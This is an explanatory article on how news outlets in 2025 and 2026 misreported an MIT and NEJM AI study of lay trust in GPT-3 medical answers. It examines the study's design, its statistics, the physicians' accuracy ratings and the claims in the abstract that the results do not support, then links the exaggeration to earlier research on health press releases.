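# How news outlets reported the MIT study on trust in AI medical advice, January 2026

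## The study and how it became news

In late January 2026, news outlets in several countries, including the Indian site NewsBytes, reported that people trust medical advice from artificial intelligence (AI) more than advice from doctors. The stories were based on one study published eight months earlier, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 300 people to judge short written answers to medical questions. Physicians had posted some of the answers on HealthTap, a website where patients put questions to doctors. GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, had generated the others. The participants rated answers to strangers' questions, and none of them saw a doctor or typed a question into a chatbot for the study.

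The team used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 older than ChatGPT, so no participant saw an answer from the kind of chatbot that readers could use in January 2026.

Four physicians had first checked GPT-3's answers for accuracy and marked each one "yes", "maybe" or "no". An AI answer counted as high-accuracy if at least two of the four marked it "yes" and none marked it "no", and as low-accuracy if most of the marks were "maybe" or "no". An answer with three "maybe" marks and one "yes" was therefore low-accuracy without a single "no". Much of the trouble with the later headlines comes from this definition of low accuracy.

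### The paper and its journal

The authors are Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn, Chethan Sarabu, Guillermo A. Cecchi and Pattie Maes. They submitted the paper to the journal in June 2023. In August 2024 they also posted a preprint, a version that anyone can read before a journal publishes it, titled *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024). The journal accepted the paper in October 2024 and published it on 13 May 2025. The preprint lists Shekar, Pataranutaporn and Maes at the MIT Media Lab, Sarabu at Stanford Medicine and Cecchi at IBM Research.

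Researchers had found that ChatGPT could write better and more empathetic replies to patients' questions than doctors did on an online forum, but only experts judged the replies. Shekar and colleagues did their study to learn how lay people judge such replies, especially poor ones, because lay people are the ones who will read them without a physician at hand.

The title changed between preprint and publication. The authors cut the clause "and view them to be as valid as doctors" and replaced "responses" with "advice". Neither title supports the January headline. The earlier title ranked AI equal to doctors, not above them, and the published title does not compare AI with doctors. Overtrusting an answer means trusting it more than its accuracy warrants, and a person can do that while trusting a doctor's answer just as much. "Advice" also somewhat overstates what participants read, which was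 a reply of some 40 to 50 words on average.

The authors also toned down one sentence of the abstract. In the preprint, that sentence described the low-accuracy AI answers as performing much like doctors' answers, "if not more". MIT Media Lab's project page, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, repeats the published abstract, which omits "if not more" from that sentence. A similar phrase remains later in the abstract, which describes people's readiness to act on bad advice as comparable with their reaction to doctors' answers, "if not stronger".

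The study appeared in NEJM AI, but some of the coverage named the New England Journal of Medicine instead. NEJM Group, a division of the Massachusetts Medical Society, publishes both journals. The older one goes back to 1812, according to NEJM Group's *in the news*. NEJM Group's *NEJM AI to Educate Clinicians About Artificial Intelligence Applications in Medicine* (2023) announced the newer one on 12 December 2023 as a peer-reviewed monthly on AI and machine learning in medicine. The authors had submitted their paper half a year before this formal launch. NEJM AI has its own editor-in-chief, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, while Eric Rubin edits the New England Journal. It also has its own serial number in library catalogues, and the US National Library of Medicine lists it as a separate periodical. The library's record, NLM's *NEJM AI*, also gives the alternative title "New England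 journal of medicine artificial intelligence", which a reporter could easily shorten to the older journal's name.

Naming the wrong journal matters because the New England Journal is among the most prestigious in medicine, and readers will doubt a claim less if it seems to come from there than from a specialist journal then in its second year. The mistake did not lead readers to take an unreviewed paper for a reviewed one, since Kohane promised at the specialist journal's launch to apply the New England Journal's standards.

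### Ratings, blinding and significance

Most of the study's findings are average ratings on a Likert scale, where participants marked their agreement with statements, such as that an answer was trustworthy, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). These ratings record what people say about a piece of text, including whether they would follow its advice, but not whether they actually follow it.

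In a blind rating, a person judges an answer without knowing whether a doctor or an AI wrote it. This is good practice because it keeps prejudice for or against machines out of the result. But a high blind rating for an AI answer shows approval of the text rather than trust in AI, since the rater did not know that AI was involved. To learn about trust in AI as a source, researchers have to tell people where an answer comes from. Shekar and colleagues did so in one of their three experiments with a source label, a line saying that the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. They assigned the labels at random, so a label could be false.

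A difference can be statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would not readily produce one that size, and still be small. In the preprint, participants rated how well they felt they understood the answers. Doctors' answers averaged 4.32 on the scale and high-accuracy AI answers 4.53. Shekar and colleagues report a p-value of 0.001 for this gap, which means that if the two kinds of answer were equally easy to understand, a gap at least that wide would turn up about once in a thousand tries. The difference is therefore very probably real, but it is only a fifth of a point, and both averages lie between "agree" and "strongly agree".

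Non-significant results cause more confusion. Doctors' answers averaged about 47 words, high-accuracy AI answers 44 and low-accuracy AI answers 40. The test for a difference in length gave a p-value of 0.154, which is not significant by the usual cut-off of 0.05. With 30 answers of each kind, and lengths that vary a great deal within each kind, the difference could be real or could be due to chance in which answers were selected, so the result does not show that the three kinds are equally long. The same caution applies wherever the study finds "no significant difference" between doctors' answers and low-accuracy AI answers.

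### The coverage of 2025

The January headline was circulating by August 2025. On August 18, a technology article, apparently from the news site ZDNET, appeared under the title *Patients trust AI's medical advice over doctors* (2025), with the addition "even when it's wrong". JikGuard, a company that sells security software for games, reposted it. The article gives the wrong month (June) and the wrong journal (the New England Journal of Medicine) for the study. The confusion may have come partly from the article's opening, which cites an essay on the shortage of doctors that Isaac Kohane, the editor of NEJM AI, wrote for the New England Journal.

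Most of the article is a fair account of the study. It tells readers that the model was OpenAI's "older" GPT-3, explains the three groups of 100 participants and the random source labels, and mentions that people were less favourable when they thought a doctor had worked with AI. But its conclusions overstate the findings in two ways. Halfway through, it describes the low-accuracy AI answers as ones that doctors considered "wrong, or at least possibly inaccurate", which is about right, but by the end it says low quality means that "the advice is wrong". It also quotes the researchers as finding that low-accuracy AI answers did "very comparably" with doctors' answers, then concludes that people are inclined to trust AI more than doctors even when the AI's answers are of low quality. Both changes are small, but the headline combines them.

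The word "patients" is also imprecise. The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that supplies volunteers for online research, and gave each of them ten questions with answers to read. Some may well have been ill, but they were not asking about their own illness and faced no consequences for trusting a wrong answer.

Digital Health Insights, a trade publication, returned to the theme on 3 November with *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025). The article names the right journal and month, but its first sentence claims that 300 people reviewed the answers without knowing the source and consistently rated AI as more trustworthy. Only the second group of 100, of whom 96 passed the screening, rated trust without knowing the source. The first 100 guessed who had written each answer and were not asked about trust, and the third 100 rated trust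 but saw source labels. The article also claims that the preference for AI "held up" when the AI was incorrect, but a few paragraphs later it quotes the study's finding that low-accuracy AI answers performed "very similarly" to doctors' answers, which is a near tie rather than a preference.

The same article offers the explanation that AI writes smooth, jargon-free prose that sounds authoritative. The study did not test this, but it is plausible, and participants did say that they understood the AI answers better. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference between the doctors' answers and the AI's on standard measures of reading ease and emotional tone. However, these measures are crude and could miss what makes a text sound competent, so the explanation may still be right.

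On 10 October, PsyPost, a psychology news site, published the most careful of the 2025 reports. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) names NEJM AI and, like the abstract, separates the results by accuracy, with high-accuracy AI answers ranked highest and low-accuracy ones roughly level with doctors' answers. Hedrih also raises an objection missing from the other two articles, which is that doctors tend to post on such forums voluntarily and probably aim to be useful without being as thorough as they could be. The results might differ in a study where doctors were clearly trying their best.

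The sample answers in the preprint support this. An American football player who asks how to tape the hands and fingers receives a paragraph with several misspellings and an unclosed bracket. The answer to someone with constant headaches after a brain injury repeats the question almost word for word, then suggests seeing a primary care physician or a neurologist. GPT-3's reply to the headache question is tidier and names the examinations that a doctor might order. A participant's preference for that reply over a hasty forum post is weak evidence of how the same person would compare a chatbot with a physician in a consulting room.

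In October 2025, WebProNews, a business and technology site, reported "over 2,000" participants and a 70% preference for AI. The study had 300 participants, and the paper contains no such percentage. The study's design would not naturally produce one, because participants rated answers one at a time and never chose between a doctor's answer and an AI's.

The sample size is close to that of *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024), which reports two experiments with 2,280 people in all. If WebProNews took its number from there, it used a study with the opposite result. Reis and colleagues showed everyone the same four exchanges between a patient and an online adviser and varied only the supposed author, who was a physician, an AI, or both together. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed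 AI was involved. In the second experiment, with 1,230 people from the United Kingdom, they were also less willing to follow it. The effects were small. In the first experiment, the gap in reliability was a little over a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely ratings spread. Still, the study had a much larger sample than the MIT team's, and it tested trust in AI as a named source, which was the subject of the headlines.

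Two other studies each come close to one of the figures. WebProNews mentions a survey experiment from the University of Arizona, and Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023) did collect 2,675 responses for *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*. However, they asked about AI in diagnosis, and *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* reports that 52% of their respondents preferred a human doctor. The closest match for the 70% is a comparison of replies to 195 online questions, which *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises. Evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of cases, but they were health professionals, and the chatbot's replies were much longer than the physicians'. WebProNews may have combined several studies, but none of these three yields 70%, and the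 source of that number remains unclear.

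## What participants were asked and how they rated the answers

### The questions and the doctors' replies

Shekar and colleagues began with 150 anonymous questions from HealthTap's public forum, 25 from each of six areas of medicine: prevention and risk factors, conditions and symptoms, diagnosis and tests, procedures and surgery, medication and treatment, and recovery and wellness. One parent asked when to worry about a three-month-old's cough. Another person asked whether medical marijuana would interact with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker. For each question, the team also collected a reply that a doctor had posted on the site.

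The forum's rules shaped those replies considerably. According to InformationWeek's *Ask A Doctor*, HealthTap initially limited replies to 400 characters, or about 70 to 80 words, and told users that the service did not offer medical advice, diagnosis or treatment. Ron Gutman, then chief executive, told InformationWeek that patients would have to visit a physician to find out more because of the limit. The free forum remained limited in later years. A doctor on HealthTap (2015) told a member that it took "short general questions only" and recommended a paid consultation for anything more detailed. Another, on HealthTap (2019), described the people answering as volunteers who might skip a question if it was repetitive or hard to understand.

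This matters for one of the study's main measures, whether an answer was "complete and satisfactory". A doctor who wrote for HealthTap under the 400-character rule was not trying to be complete, which strengthens Hedrih's objection.

HealthTap users could also see more than study participants did. The site sent each question to several doctors, displayed all their replies together, and let doctors endorse a colleague's reply by pressing an "agree" button. The parent of the coughing baby got three replies on HealthTap (2019) within two days. One doctor described the signs of a lung infection called bronchiolitis. A specialist in children's allergies and asthma advised seeing a paediatrician if the cough persisted or came with fever, distress or poor feeding. The third doctor wrote that things were "likely fine" if the baby fed vigorously and was as active as usual, but that a baby who had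 trouble feeding or breathing should be examined soon. Shekar and colleagues used only the third reply, and they do not explain how they chose when a question had several replies. The reply is reasonable, but it calls the baby "the kid" and opens with the single word "Basics".

### GPT-3's answers and the physicians' marks

The team gave each question to GPT-3 and kept one answer. They used the model's default settings, with a temperature of 0.7 and a maximum length of 256 tokens, which is somewhat under 200 words. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is. At 0.7 the same question can produce a different answer on every attempt, so a second run might have produced a good answer instead of a poor one, or the reverse. Nobody can now repeat the run with the same model, text-davinci-002. *OpenAI Deprecation Summary*, a list on the company's community forum, gives 4 January 2024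 as the date by which a successor would replace it, sixteen months before the journal published the study.

Four general physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco rated the answers, each for a $100 gift card. Under their instructions for rating accuracy, "yes" meant that all the information was accurate and up to date, "maybe" that it was open to debate or depended heavily on the situation, and "no" that the answer included something inaccurate. A physician could choose "maybe" without having found any error, since a 40-word reply to a stranger will often depend on the situation, however carefully it is written.

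The physicians rated accuracy, completeness and strength separately. Strength was the team's term for how definite the advice was. Separate ratings made sense because a physician with only one scale might have marked down an answer as inaccurate when it named a correct treatment but left out two others.

The team converted each answer's four accuracy marks into points, with 3 for "yes", 2 for "maybe" and 1 for "no", giving a total from 4 to 12. Answers with 10 or more points counted as high-accuracy and the rest as low-accuracy. An answer with two "yes" marks and two "maybe" marks scored exactly 10, the minimum for the high-accuracy group.

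The points do not quite match Shekar and colleagues' written rule, which excludes any answer with a "no" from the high group. An answer with three "yes" marks and one "no" also scores 10, which would put it in the high group. Two "yes" marks, a "maybe" and a "no" make 9, which is low by the points, although only half of the marks, not most, are "maybe" or worse. Shekar and colleagues do not mention these cases. The discrepancy affects only answers on which the physicians disagreed, but the line between high and low matters most for those answers.

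By this method, 84 of the 150 answers (56%) were high-accuracy and 66 (44%) were low-accuracy. The physicians knew that an AI had written all the answers, and the team later found that physicians rate AI answers more harshly when they know the source. Some of the 66 might have been rated high-accuracy if the physicians had not known.

The team used this material to build the set that participants saw. It contained 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers, each paired with its question.

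The team had sorted the AI answers by quality but not the doctors' answers, so participants were in effect comparing the better part of GPT-3's output, the high-accuracy group, with a mix of good and bad answers from the forum doctors. Three of the four physicians later rated the doctors' replies, but the team did not use those ratings to split the replies into a better and a worse group. This selection may explain part of any lead that high-accuracy AI answers have over doctors' answers.

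The high-accuracy and low-accuracy answers also belong to different questions, because GPT-3 answered each question only once. A hard or badly worded question is more likely to get a poor answer, and it may also leave the reader less satisfied with any answer. The physicians rated each question as easy, medium or difficult, but the preprint gives no figures for how difficulty varied across the three groups, which would have allowed a check for this problem. Participants reported understanding the questions about equally well in all three groups, which is somewhat reassuring.

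### An example: how to tape a football player's fingers

The preprint includes five questions with both answers, and one of them is the question about taping hands and fingers. The person asking is an offensive lineman who wants to prevent injuries. Players in that position push opponents back with their hands.

The doctor describes two methods. One is to tape a single finger at the joint in a figure of eight. The other is "buddy taping", where an injured finger is taped to its neighbour, with light padding between them and the joints left free. The doctor also warns that the tape should not be too tight, and says a trainer should apply it if one is available. If the tape rolls up, it can form a ring that tightens as the player moves and cuts off the circulation. An injured or swollen finger needs medical attention, not just tape.

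GPT-3's answer also offers two methods, with a reason for each. One is to tape the fingers together so that they cannot move independently, which helps to stop them from bending the wrong way or catching on something. The other is to tape the palms to protect them from blows. The answer does not mention tightness, circulation or when to see a doctor, but it is written in five complete sentences with no spelling mistakes. A reader who knows nothing about taping could easily prefer it. The preprint does not give the physicians' marks for this answer, so it could belong to either group.

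The study made the doctor's answer about taping by joining two replies that a hand surgeon posted on the same day in a HealthTap thread (2013). The first runs to 399 characters after its heading, and the second opens with "Continuing", so the surgeon had evidently run out of room. The study also ran the heading that HealthTap puts above each reply into the text, which is why the answer begins "Tape is usually: Applied one of two ways". The reply about marijuana and the pacemaker begins just as oddly, with "2 difficulties with: this question". The unclosed bracket in the taping answer may not be the surgeon's fault either, since the surgeon closed it in the original post. The misspellings are the surgeon's own, but some of what makes the doctors' answers look careless comes from taking them off the original page.

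In another of the printed examples, GPT-3's answer is worse on substance. Someone asks whether lung reduction surgery will fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air collects under the skin. The doctor says no and explains that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. GPT-3 replies in one sentence that the surgery may help but is not guaranteed to. The reply is grammatical and suitably cautious, and nothing in its wording would warn a lay reader that the surgery is meant for a different problem.

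### Experiment 1: guessing the source

The team recruited participants through Prolific, asking for equal numbers of men and women and admitting only adults fluent in English. In the first experiment, 98 people passed the screening. Each read ten questions, each with one answer, drawn at random from the set of 90, and guessed whether a doctor or an AI text generator had written each answer. They also rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5.

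Participants correctly guessed the source of 50% of the doctors' answers, 53% of the high-accuracy AI answers and 50% of the low-accuracy AI answers, about the same as chance. So they attributed doctors' answers to AI about as often as they did GPT-3's, roughly half the time, although GPT-3 wrote two-thirds of the answers in the set.

Participants were fairly confident in their guesses about whether a doctor or AI had written an answer, but they were no more confident when they were right. For doctors' answers, their confidence averaged 3.94 when they guessed correctly and 3.98 when they guessed incorrectly. The averages were 3.78 and 3.77 for high-accuracy AI answers, and 3.94 and 4.02 for low-accuracy ones. None of these differences was statistically significant.

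The result is consistent with earlier work on GPT-3. When OpenAI introduced the model in 2020, its researchers asked 80 Americans to tell the model's short news articles from human ones, and they succeeded 52% of the time. The finding is less certain to hold for later years. Shekar and colleagues submitted their paper about seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most participants had probably read little text they knew was AI-written. People who use chatbots daily may have learned to recognize chatbot writing, which has also changed since then. Participants could also have averaged 50% if some answers fooled almost everyone and others almost no one.

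In the first experiment, participants could not guess who had written an answer, so leaving out the source was enough to make the ratings in the second experiment blind.

### Experiment 2: rating answers without knowing the source

In the second experiment, 96 different people each read ten answers, again drawn from the set of 90, without being told the source. They said whether each answer was valid, yes or no, and used the five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that it was trustworthy and that it was complete and satisfactory. They then rated whether they would need to look for more information, would follow the advice, and would seek medical attention.

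| Measure | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (share answering yes) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.87 | High-accuracy AI above doctors |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 | High-accuracy AI above doctors |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 | High-accuracy AI above doctors |
| Would need more information (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.65 | 3.88 | None |
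| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 | None |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 | None |

Participants rated high-accuracy AI answers above doctors' answers on the first three measures. On validity, they rejected about one in five doctors' answers but only one in twenty high-accuracy AI answers. On trustworthiness, the high-accuracy AI answers scored 0.41 points higher, a moderate difference of about four-tenths of a standard deviation that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005).

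Low-accuracy AI answers fell between the other two groups on all three measures. On trustworthiness, they scored 0.21 points above the doctors' answers and 0.20 below the high-accuracy AI answers, and neither difference was significant. The coverage emphasized that people rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. But participants also did not reliably rate GPT-3's better answers above the ones physicians doubted, even when the source could not have influenced them. This is more worrying for anyone who gets medical information from a chatbot without a doctor to check it.

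Differences that were not significant in this study may still be real. Each kind of answer received about 300 ratings, but these are not independent, because some participants rate everything generously and nearly everyone gives a confusing answer low ratings. The team therefore used a linear mixed-effects model, which treats each rating as the sum of the average for that kind of answer, the participant's leniency, the merits of the particular answer, and whatever is left over. With only 30 answers of each kind, the variation among participants and answers leaves considerable uncertainty about the averages.

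The team also adjusted the p-values upward, because making three comparisons raises the chance that at least one will show a difference by luck. The adjusted p-value for the gap in trustworthiness between doctors' answers and low-accuracy AI answers is 0.16. The reported p-values imply a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost half a point in favour of the low-accuracy AI answers to slightly in favour of the doctors' answers. A study with several times as many answers might well have found that participants preferred even the low-accuracy AI answers to the doctors' forum replies, or it might have found no meaningful difference.

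Chatbot users get good and bad answers mixed together, so the most useful comparison would be between the doctors' answers and all of GPT-3's. The paper does not report this comparison, but it can be roughly estimated. If the 30 answers in each AI group are typical of the 84 and 66 from which they came, GPT-3's answers as a whole would average about 4.17 for trustworthiness, against 3.85 for the doctors'. The selection of the better AI answers therefore probably does not account for the whole lead, and people in these blind ratings do seem to have thought somewhat better of GPT-3's text than of the forum doctors'.

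The evidence of a difference is weaker for participants' willingness to follow the advice, which averaged 3.68 for doctors' answers, 4.00 for high-accuracy AI answers and 3.85 for low-accuracy ones. The order is the same as for trustworthiness, but the overall test gave a p-value of 0.094. Shekar and colleagues describe this as "a relatively equal tendency" to follow all three, which is too strong for a result so close to the cut-off for statistical significance. Whatever kind of answer they read, participants also tended to agree that they would need to look for more information.

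Each of these last three questions began with the instruction "Imagine you are asking your doctor this question" and then asked what the participant would do after receiving the response. Participants did not know who had written the answer, so many who said they would follow GPT-3's advice may have been thinking of it as a doctor's. These ratings are therefore poor evidence of how many people would follow advice they knew came from AI. A third experiment, in which the answers carried source labels, came closer to measuring that.

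The people in the second group were also fairly young. Of the 96, 83 were under 50 and only one was 65 or older, although older people have the most medical decisions to make. The authors acknowledge this, and add that recruiting online may have favoured people who are comfortable with technology. They call the use of single questions with single answers a crucial limitation, since doctors usually ask for more details before giving advice. The format prevented the doctors from doing this, but made little difference to GPT-3 because the team had set it to answer one question at a time anyway.

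### Length, tone and ease of reading

Participants may have rated the answers on style rather than medical content. Shekar and colleagues checked three features of the text, the first of which was length. The AI answers were, if anything, slightly shorter, so extra length is unlikely to explain their appeal.

The researchers measured tone with VADER, a program that scores a text between −1 and 1 by adding up the emotional charge of its words. The averages were 0.03 for doctors' answers, −0.13 for high-accuracy AI answers and 0.05 for low-accuracy ones, and again the differences were not significant. VADER's developers designed it for social media posts. In a medical answer, it counts words such as "pain" and "injury" as negative whether the writer is kind or brusque, so its scores are a poor measure of bedside manner.

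The third check was the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Doctors' answers had an average readability score of 24.6, compared with 20.8 for high-accuracy AI answers and 30.4 for low-accuracy AI answers, where higher scores mean easier text (p = 0.25). Scores between 10 and 30 supposedly indicate text for university graduates. Yet participants, about half of whom had no degree, mostly agreed that they understood what they read.

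The formula works badly on texts this short. In a 40-word answer, replacing a one-syllable word with "electromyography", which GPT-3 used in its reply about headaches, lowers the score by almost 13 points, more than the largest gap between the three averages. The formula also doesn't account for spelling, whether one sentence follows from the last, or a heading that has run into the text.

Participants reported understanding the AI answers better than the doctors' answers, a difference that these measures did not show. In the second experiment, their agreement that they understood the answer averaged 3.97 for doctors' answers, 4.58 for high-accuracy AI answers and 4.48 for low-accuracy ones. Both AI averages were significantly higher than the doctors' (p < 0.0001), and the gaps of 0.61 and 0.51 points were larger than any on trustworthiness or completeness. The first experiment had found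 the same pattern, with gaps of about a fifth of a point. The gaps grew mostly because the doctors' average was a third of a point lower in the second experiment. The two experiments had different participants but drew the doctors' answers from the same set, so the drop shows how far these averages can move by chance.

Shekar and colleagues argue that the three checks rule out language as an explanation for the ratings. The ratings for understanding count against this, since people may naturally trust an answer more if it is easy to follow, or less if it is full of typing errors. Clarity cannot be the whole explanation, because participants understood the two kinds of AI answer about equally well but rated only the high-accuracy ones significantly more trustworthy than the doctors' answers. It could still account for much of the gap. The researchers could have tested this by correcting the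 doctors' spelling, removing the stray headings, leaving the medical content alone and asking new participants to rate the result. They did not, so the study cannot show whether participants preferred GPT-3's advice or its tidier prose.

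## Where the paper's abstract goes further than its results

Most of the published abstract is accurate. Participants could not tell the AI answers from the doctors' answers, and rated the high-accuracy AI answers higher for validity, trustworthiness and completeness. But Shekar and colleagues also make claims in the abstract that their results do not support, and a journalist in a hurry may read only the abstract. The preprint's abstract makes the same claims in nearly the same words, so it is fair to check them against the preprint's detailed results.

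### What physicians thought of the answers

In the abstract, the authors write that both experts and nonexperts showed bias, "finding AI-generated responses to be more thorough and accurate than doctors' responses". The experts were physicians, and their ratings do not show this.

Source labels had influenced some of the lay ratings, so the team tested whether they also influenced physicians. Three of the four physicians who had marked GPT-3's 150 answers also rated the HealthTap doctors' replies to the same questions, and they always knew whether a doctor or an AI had written what they were reading. Six other general physicians from the same two universities gave blind ratings in two groups of three. The team split the questions at random into two halves of 75. One group read doctors' replies to the first half and GPT-3's answers to the second, and the other group read the reverse. Every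 answer therefore received three blind ratings, and no blind rater saw two answers to the same question. A stricter group would lower the averages for doctors and AI alike.

The team scored the accuracy marks as before, so an answer's total from three physicians could range from 3 to 9. It also totalled the ratings for strength (how definite the advice was) and completeness.

| Average total (3–9) | Doctors, blind | AI, blind | Doctors, source known | AI, source known |
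|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8.24 | 8.11 | 8.12 | 7.00 |
| Strength | 7.73 | 7.65 | 7.60 | 7.13 |
| Completeness | 7.43 | 7.23 | 7.29 | 6.29 |

The doctors' answers scored higher on every measure, whether or not the raters knew the source. In the blind ratings, the differences were small and not significant (p = 0.23 for accuracy, 0.57 for strength and 0.27 for completeness). The gap in accuracy was 20 points over all 150 answers, as if one physician had chosen "maybe" instead of "yes" for 20 of them. Given the spread of the scores, the true gap per answer could be anywhere from about a third of a point in the doctors' favour to less than a tenth of a point in GPT-3's. These physicians therefore probably had no sizeable preference for the AI answers.

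When the physicians knew the source, the gap in accuracy grew to 168 points, and the doctors' lead was significant on all three measures. Nearly all of the change came from lower marks for GPT-3. The gap between doctors and AI clearly depended on blinding for accuracy (p < 0.001) and completeness (p = 0.001), but less clearly for strength (p = 0.08). In the body of the preprint, Shekar and colleagues conclude that physicians are biased against AI answers when they know the source, which is almost the opposite of what they write in the abstract.

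The evidence for this bias is good but not conclusive. Different physicians gave the blind and the non-blind ratings, and the team did not assign them at random. The three who knew the source hardly marked down the doctors' replies, which suggests that they were not simply stricter in general. But three is a small number, and they may have been especially strict about faults that are common in GPT-3's answers, such as vagueness. They also rated GPT-3's answers as a separate task, while the blind raters read a mixture. The lower marks may not reflect prejudice, because a physician who knows that a machine wrote an answer may check it more closely and find errors that others miss.

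A later sentence in the abstract correctly reports that experts rated AI answers significantly higher when they did not know the source. The comparison is with physicians' ratings of AI answers when they did know the source, not with ratings of the doctors' answers. The authors may have confused these two comparisons in the faulty sentence. A reporter who copies the faulty sentence tells readers that physicians think AI gives better answers than their colleagues do.

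The authors write in the abstract that experts and nonexperts still valued a doctor's involvement, but the physicians' questionnaire did not cover this. The claim is closer to the truth for lay people, but only for high-accuracy AI answers. In the third experiment, they trusted these answers more when the label named a doctor as the source. They trusted them no more when the label named a doctor assisted by AI than when it named AI alone, so it is not clear that a doctor's involvement was enough to reassure them.

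### Harmful advice and unnecessary care

The authors also write in the abstract that participants showed "a high tendency to follow the potentially harmful medical advice" in low-accuracy answers. Participants did tend to agree that they would follow these answers, so "high" is reasonable, but their willingness did not differ significantly for the other two kinds of answer.

The results give less support to "harmful". The team did not ask the physicians whether following the advice could hurt anyone. The accuracy ratings don't measure this, because an inaccurate answer can be harmless and an accurate one can be dangerous if it leaves out a warning. Some of GPT-3's 66 low-accuracy answers may well have been dangerous, and the word "potentially" allows for the uncertainty, but the study did not count how many were.

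According to the same sentence, what participants read led them to "incorrectly seek unnecessary medical attention." But their intention to seek care did not differ significantly between the kinds of answer either. The team also did not establish which of the people asking the questions needed a doctor, so it could not know that the care was unnecessary. Some probably did need one, such as the person with constant headaches since a traumatic brain injury.

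To show that the answers caused the intention, the team would also have needed a group that read only the questions, because many people who imagine having constant headaches will intend to see a doctor whatever answer they read.

Some of the AI responses advised people to seek care. GPT-3's reply about medical marijuana and the pacemaker, for example, twice recommends consulting a healthcare provider, so participants who said they would seek medical attention after reading it were only doing as it suggested. Seeking care can also protect people from bad advice, since a doctor may correct it before it does harm. The people most at risk are those who would follow a bad answer without consulting anyone. The study reports separate averages for following advice and seeking care, so readers can't tell from them how many such people there were.

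The preprint's wording becomes stronger from the results to the conclusion. In the results, the authors report no significant difference in trustworthiness between low-accuracy AI answers and doctors' answers. In a discussion heading, they write that the low-accuracy answers "are deemed more trustworthy", although they concede in the text below it that the difference was not significant. In the conclusion, they write that participants clearly preferred AI answers on every measure, including persuasion. Their closest measure of persuasion was willingness to follow the advice, which did not differ significantly. The published abstract ends with a warning about "increased trust" in inaccurate AI advice, but participants did not trust this advice significantly more than doctors' advice.

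### The word "overtrust"

To show that people overtrust something, researchers have to measure both how much people trust it and how much trust it deserves. The best evidence for the title's claim is how participants rated the low-accuracy answers, which doesn't depend on any comparison with doctors. Physicians doubted these answers, yet participants mostly accepted them as valid and trustworthy. If lay people could recognise a doubtful answer, they should have rated these much lower than the high-accuracy answers. Their ratings were only slightly lower, and none of the differences was significant (p = 0.12 for validity, 0.16 for trustworthiness and 0.18 for completeness). Someone who finds an answer trustworthy when physicians mostly marked it "maybe" or "no" may well be trusting it too much. The authors also find it concerning that even an older model's poor answers were so convincing.

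However, the ratings did fall on all three measures, and a larger study might have confirmed that people can partly tell the difference. It is also unclear how much trust a "maybe" answer deserves. If a physician chose "maybe" because the right advice depends on the patient's situation, participants could sensibly find the answer broadly trustworthy and still look for more information, as they tended to say they would.

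The physicians' experiment raises a more serious problem, because the blind raters were much more generous than the physicians who had originally classed the answers. With three raters, the team set the minimum for high accuracy at 7 points. Given the average and spread of the blind ratings, at most about one in six of GPT-3's answers can have scored below 7, whereas 44% counted as low-accuracy in the original ratings. Blinding may not explain the whole difference, because the minimum is somewhat easier to reach with three raters than with four. Still, many of the answers that participants supposedly overtrusted might have satisfied a physician who did not know their source. The team would have needed an independent standard, such as clinical guidelines, to find out which physicians were right.

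The doctors' answers averaged 8.24 points rather than 9, so the blind raters had doubts about some of them too. The team did not report whether lay people trusted these doubtful answers as much as the sound ones. If lay people did, the finding would be that they have trouble judging short medical answers, whoever writes them.

The rest of the title, "despite Low Accuracy", could also suggest that most of the AI's advice was inaccurate, but 56% of GPT-3's answers were high-accuracy even by the harsher ratings. Yarza Navarro-Schär, in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, an essay for the MIT AgeLab, summarizes the findings more cautiously, saying that many respondents rated AI answers as "at least as trustworthy" as physicians' answers.

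### Where exaggeration in health news begins

Much of the exaggeration in health news begins before journalists write anything, though they often get the blame. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *Association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases from 20 leading UK universities with the journal articles behind them and with 668 resulting news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the journal article in giving advice, claiming cause and effect based only on correlations, or drawing conclusions about humans from non-human studies.

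By this standard, 40% of the press releases exaggerated advice, 33% exaggerated causal claims and 36% exaggerated conclusions about humans drawn from non-human studies. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did so too, compared with 18% when it did not. The figures were 86% and 10% for conclusions about humans, and 58% and 17% for advice. Press releases that exaggerated did not receive significantly more coverage.

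Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The link was just as strong for causal claims (82% against 16%) and still strong for conclusions about humans (72% against 9%), but it disappeared for advice. They suspect their measure of advice was at fault, because it counted a press officer's sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as an exaggeration. They also describe a Dutch study that confirmed the link between press releases and news. Unlike the British studies, it found that exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to receive coverage.

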